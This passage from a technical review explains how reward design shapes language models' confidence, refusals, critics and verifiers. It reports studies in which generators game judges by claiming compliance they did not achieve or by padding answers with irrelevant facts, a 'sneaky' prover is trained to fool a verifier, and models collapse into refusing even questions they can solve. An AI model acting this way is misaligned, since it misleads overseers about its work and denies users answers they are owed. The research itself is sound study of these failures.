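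He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a four-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks.

The model responded to the target but did not reliably meet it. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 points. A model trained without any penalty fell short by only slightly more. The results also do not show how well the method would work with an unreliable judge, because the questions had known answers.

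Yue and Vance's results suggest that combining a higher reward for abstaining with a lenient judge might not work well. They raised the credit for "I don't know" to 0.85, also without dividing by the standard deviation, and left the Qwen judge at its default cut. The Qwen model abstained on 17% of new questions and answered 33% wrongly. With the answer key in place of the judge and the same credit, it abstained on 38% and answered 16% wrongly. The judge's average error rates would imply more caution, but a judge often accepts the same wrong answer every time. For such an answer, b is 1, and no credit below 1 makes abstaining worthwhile.

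Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model drift toward refusing everything, including questions it can still solve, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If the model answers with probability s, the effect of the reward and the pull of the KL penalty toward the original model both contain the factor s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when s is 0.01, so once answers become rare, both effects are too weak to do much to bring them back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, which looks like progress.

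The proof requires that answering everything would lose points on average and that different questions share the part of the model that determines whether it answers. Within ten training steps in Che and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model eventually recovered.

A strict verifier makes the first condition easier to meet, because false rejections lower the average reward for answering. This may help explain a failure in Yue and Vance's experiment. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question. These models had lost knowledge. Without the option to abstain, they answered 4% of new questions correctly, down from 26% before training.

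One possible remedy is to adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. *CalibraRL* (2026) proposes this for models that answer from retrieved documents, after finding that one sometimes abstained on questions it usually got right. Che and colleagues instead have the model always answer and state its confidence, so that the developer can apply a confidence threshold after training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) connects the two kinds of reward by showing that combining abstention rewards for many different targets produces a reward for stated confidence.

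### Leaving out details

In a long answer, a model can withhold information by leaving out the claims it is less sure of, without saying "I don't know". *Precision*, a common measure of factuality, encourages this. It is the fraction of claims that a verifier finds supported, so a claim counts against the answer unless the evidence supports it.

Adding a claim raises the expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer. Each time a model drops its weakest claim, the average rises, and the next-weakest claim may become a liability too. Suppose a model could make five claims, with chances of 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of being right:

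| Claims kept, surest first | Expected precision | Expected score with 1 added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 93% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.48 |

Precision is highest when the model makes only one claim. The last column uses the formula from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one to avoid dividing by zero. Adding one also penalizes very short answers, and the highest-scoring answer in the example keeps three claims.

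Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give more factual long answers, using a verifier that split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. They first had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Reinforcement learning had a different effect. Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision alone leads to shorter answers, but in their own comparison of rewards, the number of supported claims went up:

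| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The extra 1 in the formula may be part of the reason, since it favors longer answers. The model still became less helpful, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

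Rewarding detail made this worse, because irrelevant facts also count as detail. Adding a second judge helped. It compared each answer with one from the original model and rewarded the better one. The model kept most of the gain in precision, and its answers became more helpful than before. AI systems produced all of these scores, and Chen and colleagues did not check them against human ratings.

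## When does a generator learn to sound certain?

A generator learns to sound certain when confident wording earns more reward than cautious wording for the same answer. The verifier may treat a hedge such as "I think" as a defect, or treat an assurance such as "I have checked this" as evidence. Even a verifier that ignores tone can have this effect if it never rewards the generator for admitting doubt.

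Suppose a generator gives the same wrong answer to a question eight times, hedging in four responses and stating it flatly in the other four. If the verifier accepts only the flat responses, those get an advantage of +1 and the hedged ones get −1. All eight responses give the same answer, so the generator can learn only about wording from them.

A judge can reward a generator for sounding certain and still be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when they contain no hedges, but 70% and 20% when they do. Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.5 in both cases. A generator that is right 60% of the time gets 70% of its answers accepted without hedges and 50% with them, so dropping hedges raises its acceptance rate by 20 percentage points.

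Both defaults can cause the problem, but they favor different wording. A skeptical judge may take an assurance as its reason to accept, and a permissive judge may take a hedge as its reason to reject:

| Wording of the same answer | Skeptical judge that counts assurances as proof | Permissive judge that counts hedges as faults |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but I think it's 37." | reject | reject |
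| "It's 37." | reject | accept |
| "It's 37. I have checked every step." | accept | accept |

The skeptical judge teaches the generator to add assurances, and the permissive one teaches it to drop hedges.

### Reward models that penalize hedges

Part of the bias toward sounding certain comes from human annotators. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the preference data that developers use to train reward models and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. They concluded that training on human feedback contributes substantially to overconfidence in language models.

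In a trivia game experiment, participants relied on an AI assistant nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and about as often when it simply stated an answer. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A generator can therefore seem certain just by leaving out the hedge.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response. In the paper's own training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model generally raised accuracy but made calibration worse.

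Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and math. In their view, a reward model that is capable of the task should rank the responses in this order:

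1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

This order allows a small penalty for hedging a right answer. But all five models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues corrected the bias without retraining the models. Their method works on a model's activations, the list of numbers that the model computes from a response and then converts into a reward:

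1. They collect the activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers.
2. They subtract the average for the direct versions from the average for the hedged ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging.
3. For each new response with activations h, they remove some or all of the part that lies along p before the model computes the reward:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

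For example, if p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), then α = 1 gives (0, 4) and α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4).

With α = 1, the penalty for hedging shrank in all five models. They then tended to score direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers. They measured how closely the label that a reward model preferred tracked whether the model could identify the right answer. The table gives the correlations for three of the models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

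| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The best strength differs between models, and at α = 1.5 the correlation was below 0.06 for all five. A developer would therefore need labeled questions to choose α. Fein and colleagues did not train a generator with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear how much overconfidence the correction would prevent. The correction also made the reward models favor hedges more in general, so a generator might learn to hedge too often.

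Judges vary widely in how much assertive wording sways them. For a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of responses that people had already ranked. They rewrote the better response to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so. Then they counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong:

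| Judge or reward model | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 68.4% |

The two Llama-based reward models in this table had similar accuracy on the original pairs, 86.0% and 84.1%, but the second was over three times as easy to sway. Prometheus did worst, although its developers fine-tuned it specifically for judging. The benchmark may understate the problem, because it includes only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human ranking after the rewriting. This filter removes pairs whose meaning the rewriting accidentally changed, but it also removes pairs whose new wording misled Gemini.

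### Rubrics that discourage doubt

A developer can also write a preference for certainty into the *rubric*, the list of criteria that a judge applies. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes the rubric that the model used to judge its own open-ended answers in training. The report warns that this rubric "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It names two causes:

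- **A ban on self-qualification.** The rules forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong".
- **A preference for one clear answer.** When the user expects a choice, the response should offer "a single, well-defined answer". This can discourage a response that gives several perspectives on an open question.

The report says that the model may therefore "occasionally overstate certainty", but it does not measure how often this happens.

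The same rubric forbids sentences that explain why the response is good, which should discourage empty assurances. Because it also bans hedges, the safest wording is a flat statement. The trivia players trusted flat statements about as much as explicit claims of certainty, so wording without hedges or assurances is not neutral.

Developers have reason to distrust rubrics that reward caution, since an evasive answer can satisfy them. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics automatically, has a prompt for finding such criteria. One of its examples is "Does not fabricate data", which a response can satisfy by saying nothing. Another is "Labels any assumed values as assumptions". The suggested replacement for this one is to check that the response states the value and uses it consistently. That check rewards useful work, but a generator could then earn the same reward whether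 or not it told the user that the value was a guess.

### How training removes refusals

The clearest evidence from training comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, in which Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 math problems. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The verifier was a program that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, without judging tone.

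All of these problems had answers, so "I don't know" never earned a reward. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for guessing. Shi and colleagues then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as problems with missing information. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards.

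As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by removing or changing information. In one problem, for example, it replaced the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers". The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the models refused after training without and with these problems:

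| Model | Altered competition problems | Math word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The two versions of each model differ only in a tenth of the training data, which is good evidence that the added problems caused the extra refusals. Accuracy on ordinary math problems mostly fell by no more than five points, but it fell by up to ten points on a set of 40 contest problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy fell from 36% to 25%.

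It is less clear how well the models learned to recognize which questions have answers. The tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% in the last column. The training data also contained mistakes. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that only about 87% were correct.

### Answers that certify themselves

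A generator can also learn to vouch for its own work. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four reward models. One, Rubric-ARM-8B, compares two responses by reading them and cannot run code. The generator trained with it often ended its answers by claiming that it had followed the instructions.

| | Before training | After training with Rubric-ARM-8B |
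|---|---|---|
| Answers that end with a summary or self-assessment, out of 541 | 10 | 133 |
| Answers that explicitly claim compliance, out of 541 | 1 | 56 |
| Prompts with every instruction followed, strict score | 72.1% | 63.4% |
| Score on a general chat benchmark | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| The same benchmark, adjusted for style | 53.1 | 55.6 |

The generator claimed compliance more often but complied less. The claims themselves may have broken some instructions, because the instruction-following test's looser score rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.4%. That score also accepts a response if it passes once its first or last line is removed.

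Liu and Wang's own judge, ReVeR, runs a short program to check anything it can count. In one example, the user asked for at least 15 uses of the letter "p". The program counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other, and ReVeR preferred the first in all six runs. Rubric-ARM-8B checked the same requirement by reading the responses and preferred the second every time. ReVeR also has a skeptical default, scoring a firm requirement 0 if the evidence is insufficient. Generators trained with it claimed compliance in at most 2 of the 541 answers.

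This comparison suggests that a skeptical default is safer when the judge can check the work itself, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the two reward models differ in size, training and scoring method. Rubric-RM-8B also judges by reading, and the generator trained with it claimed compliance only once. Liu and Wang say the pattern is consistent with the generator exploiting the reward, but they did not test whether adding a false claim to an answer raises its score.

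### Longer answers with more claims

Rubrics can also make answers longer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and classified 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, held 90.2% of the total weight, while items that check whether a statement is true or penalize unwanted content held 8.6%.

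With a strong judge as the verifier, a trained model satisfied 42.5% of the presence items, up from 27.6%. On the other group, its score fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

Three frontier models then compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

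Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between presence items and these changes correlational. Answers that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer and to make more claims, but no run changed only the balance of the rubric. Retraining with more weight on false or unwanted content would test the explanation directly.

Longer answers are not necessarily more confident, and presence items can reward caution. A model can satisfy an item that asks for a disclaimer by adding the same one to every answer, but readers can't tell from it which claims are doubtful. The verifiers also accepted some answers that lacked required qualifications. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge had accepted a rubric item that all three frontier models rejected. In 16.6% of them, the answer contained the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. Accepting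 such answers removes the incentive to include the qualification.

### Scoring stated confidence

The developer can instead ask the generator to state its confidence as a number and reward it for the accuracy of that number. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the generator its best average score when it reports its actual probability estimate.

The Brier score, the earlier measure of a judge's calibration, is such a rule. With a stated confidence of q, the penalty is (q − 1)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. For an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, the penalties are:

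| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.36 |

If the true chance is p and the generator states q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

Some sensible-looking rules reward overstated confidence. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.48 at a stated confidence of 60%, 0.41 at 95% and 0.40 at 100%. The generator would do best by claiming certainty whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong.

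One of Leng and colleagues' remedies has a similar weakness. It removes the stated confidence s from the response before the reward model scores it, so that s cannot affect the score. It then adds 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5) to the reward, where r is the response's score and r̄ is a running average of recent scores. This term rewards full confidence most when the expected score is above that average, and zero confidence most when it is below. The method still made the models better calibrated than ordinary training did, and it needed no labeled answers.

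*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which combines correctness with the Brier score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns about 0.24. An honest generator earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

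That second incentive depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With natural logarithms and equal weight on correctness and calibration, an honest answer that is 60% likely to be right earns about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The Brier version removes this incentive to answer wrongly, because the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0 and any honest attempt with some chance of success earns more on average.

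*Beyond Binary Rewards* confirmed this on a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic score, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration error and accuracy were both 0.00. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was 0.02. The task was designed to test the choice of scoring rule, so it provides little evidence about calibration in ordinary use.

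RLCR checks answers against a known reference. If a fallible judge decides what counts as correct, the Brier score teaches the generator to predict the judge's verdict. With acceptance rates a for right answers and b for wrong ones, the best confidence to state is b + p(a − b). For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the lenient and strict judges from the abstention example lead to very different numbers:

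| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Best confidence to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 81% |
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 25% |

A permissive default can therefore produce overconfidence, and a skeptical one underconfidence, even under a proper scoring rule. The earlier correction for pass rates also recovers p here if a and b are the same for all answers. But if the generator has found a type of wrong answer that the judge always accepts, it scores best by stating 100% confidence in those answers. The generator would then appear perfectly calibrated when measured against the judge's verdicts.

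## How are critics trained to doubt without inventing faults?

A critic needs both a reward for finding real faults and a penalty for reporting faults that aren't there. Without the penalty it learns to report faults in everything, and without the reward it learns to report none, which normally lets every output pass.

Suppose a critic earns 1 for each real fault it reports and loses k for each invented one. As with Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers, reporting a suspicion pays only if its chance p of being right is high enough:

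p > k / (1 + k)

Take a critic with four suspicions about a program, which have a 95%, 60%, 30% and 5% chance of being right:

| Penalty k | Reports suspicions above | Comments | Real faults expected | Invented faults expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The penalty therefore sets the critic's default verdict. But applying it requires someone to know which reported faults are real, and developers train critics largely because people struggle to identify real faults themselves.

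### Planting known bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model from 2024 that comments on code, got around this with bugs that people had planted. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe four steps:

1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
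2. The same contractors compare four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own descriptions. They rate, from 1 to 7, whether each critique catches the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or includes a nitpick or a "fake problem". They also give an overall rating.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to score highly with the reward model.

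Planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

Contractors had instructions to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, so the overall rating rewarded reporting real faults and penalized inventing faults. The resulting critic was cautious. On bugs that people had earlier found in ChatGPT's code, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, although its comments were more precise. McAleese and colleagues attribute the lower comprehensiveness partly to this caution and partly to a smaller training budget. The critic had also learned to omit kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

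A search procedure then made the critiques longer. Each comment in a critique refers to a quoted passage of code, so the search forces the model to start a quotation and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes each add another comment, and repeats this until it has 28 critiques. It picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

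For example, suppose a critique with two comments has a score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.5. A modifier of 0.1 per comment raises the scores to 1.2 and 1.0, so the search picks the short critique. A modifier of 0.3 raises them to 1.6 and 2.0, so it picks the long one. A developer can change the balance between missed and invented faults this way without retraining the critic. OpenAI tried settings that gave an average of two, three, four or five comments and used the four-comment setting for most results. Since every candidate starts with a quotation, the search can't return an empty critique, even when the code has no faults.

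### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were experienced contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones over 80% of the time on planted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

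CriticGPT also invented problems and raised nitpicks much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In one example, a program meant to open files only inside the folder "/safedir" checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT correctly warned that a similarly named folder would pass the check. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of its other complaints.

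Teams of people and CriticGPT did better on this balance than the model alone. Contractors started with the model's critique as a draft, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's and had fewer invented faults and nitpicks, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time.

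In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, people rechecked the answer using its critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rate was 6%. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. For the other 76% of flagged answers, the rating did not fall substantially.

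An early critic did not significantly help contractors pick which of two programs correctly solved a difficult competition problem.

### Training against a model that tries to cheat

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could learn to plant the bugs themselves. Another OpenAI project did something similar with math. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a generator, which they call the prover, to write solutions for a much smaller verifier. The verifier gives each solution a score but does not describe its faults. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

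- **Completeness:** The prover writes right solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** The verifier rejects wrong solutions, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

A verifier can satisfy the first property alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything. Neither property holds perfectly for language models, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for few errors of either kind.

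The prover's prompt randomly assigns it one of two roles. In both, it should convince the verifier, but the "helpful" role should write correct solutions and the "sneaky" role should write wrong ones. The disclosure argument in game theory assumes that nobody can forge proof, whereas here the sneaky role produces forgeries so that the verifier can learn to recognize them.

Each round of training has two phases:

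1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its training data contains equal numbers of both, written by the original prover and by the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning against this verifier. In the main experiment, the round ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions convince the verifier as much as the helpful role's right ones.

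The prover and the verifier both restart from their original weights in every round. Only the verifier's training data changes.

The most successful reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The table shows the reward for solutions that score 0.8 above that average or 0.3 below it:

| Solution | Verifier's score against the average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
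|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Right | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

A solution with a below-average score gets −1 even if it is correct and comes from a helpful prover. Under this skeptical default, a solution must be convincing to earn any positive reward. Another version gave the verifier's score to every solution that suited the prover's role and −2 to all others. It worked less well, possibly because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the math.

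### What the prover learned

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and its solutions stayed coherent. The sneaky prover's early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The sneaky prover also needed more and more training steps to fool the verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues also gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. The contractors became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

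For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right final answer. It became the most accurate model, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. People took longer to check them and made more mistakes. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the original model but less accurate than this one, and they call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that a developer might avoid some of it by letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result for readers.

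The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Better settings might have fixed these problems. The study covers only grade-school math problems with known answers.

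### Checking whether the faults are real

A verifier that returns only a score cannot invent a specific fault, but one that explains its score can. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained such a verifier for mathematical proofs. It lists the problems it finds and then gives one of three scores:

- **1** for a complete, rigorous proof with every step justified
- **0.5** for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
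- **0** for a proof with fatal errors or severe gaps

The grading rules penalize missing evidence. A proof can't get a score of 1 if it relies on a published result without proving it, even if the result is true.

At first, the verifier's reward depended only on its format and on how close its score s′ came to an expert's score s:

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

With this reward, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score for made-up reasons and still earn full marks. The remedy was a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Training had three steps:

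1. Experts scored proofs, and a first verifier learned to predict their scores.
2. Experts rated that verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings.
3. The verifier trained again, with its score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.

For a proof that experts score 0, the new reward works as follows if the meta-verifier judges correctly:

| Verifier's report | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Total |
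|---|---|---|---|
| Only real faults, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Some real and some invented faults, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only invented faults, score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No faults, score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row reflects an instruction in the meta-verifier's prompt to treat any analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious errors. The meta-verifier therefore penalizes only invented faults, and the score reward penalizes the failure to report real ones.

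For minor faults, this combination slightly favors silence. Suppose the verifier suspects a single minor error, which has probability q of being real. The expert score is 0.5 if the error is real and 1 if it isn't. Reporting the error earns 1 if it is real and 0 otherwise, which averages q. Staying silent earns 0.5 if it is real and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − q/2. Reporting therefore has the higher average reward only if q is above 2/3. Without the meta-verifier, reporting an error that isn't there would still earn 0.5, and the threshold would be 1/2. Shao and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their reward.

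On held-out proofs, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to produce analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Meta-verification also let Shao and colleagues check a proof many times. If a verifier has a 20% chance of spotting an error in one attempt, eight independent attempts find it 83% of the time. But if it also has a 5% chance of inventing a fault each time, eight attempts produce at least one invented fault in 34% of sound proofs. A second check on each reported fault can filter out the invented ones.

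The researchers used this to label new proofs automatically. A proof got the lowest score any analysis had given it if enough analyses with that score passed the second check, and a 1 if no attempt found a legitimate fault. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. Their default was permissive, but only after repeated attempts to find a fault had failed. In the last two training iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

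### Rewarding a generator for admitting faults

Shao and colleagues also trained a generator with this verifier. When they had asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim that the proof was right even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward, and the self-assessment for 24%. The self-assessment earns its share if its score matches the verifier's and the faults it lists are real:

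| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no faults, score 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | an invented fault, score 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | the real fault, score 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | no faults, score 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | the real faults, score 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | no faults, score 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault always earns more than hiding it, and a better proof always earns more than a worse one.

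When the trained generator revised its proofs using its own assessments, the verifier's scores rose with more rounds of revision. When it chose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs scored well above average. On competition problems that it failed to solve fully, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. Human experts graded its final competition proofs, which included complete solutions to 11 of the 12 problems on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

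### Steps that are neither good nor bad

A verifier's training labels can also contain a default. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels for single steps in math solutions. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor but valid suggestion, and it let the researchers decide later whether ambiguity should count for or against a solution.

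The reward model estimates the probability of each label for each step, and a solution's score is the product of its steps' chances of being good. The following example has two solutions with three steps each:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: positive / neutral / negative | 90% / 8% / 2% | 95% / 1% / 4% |
| Step 2 | 50% / 45% / 5% | 85% / 3% / 12% |
| Step 3 | 95% / 3% / 2% | 95% / 2% / 3% |
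| Score if neutral counts as good | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.91 | 0.96 × 0.88 × 0.97 = 0.82 |
| Score if neutral counts as bad | 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.43 | 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.77 |

Solution A wins under the permissive rule and loses under the skeptical one, all because of one ambiguous step.

Lightman and colleagues found that it made little difference whether neutral steps counted as good or bad. Their reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time when neutral counted as good and 77.4% when it counted as bad, a difference of four problems. When they scored each solution by its weakest step instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. With so many candidates, there is often a correct solution without ambiguous steps. The choice could matter more in training, where every solution's score counts, but they did not train the generator.

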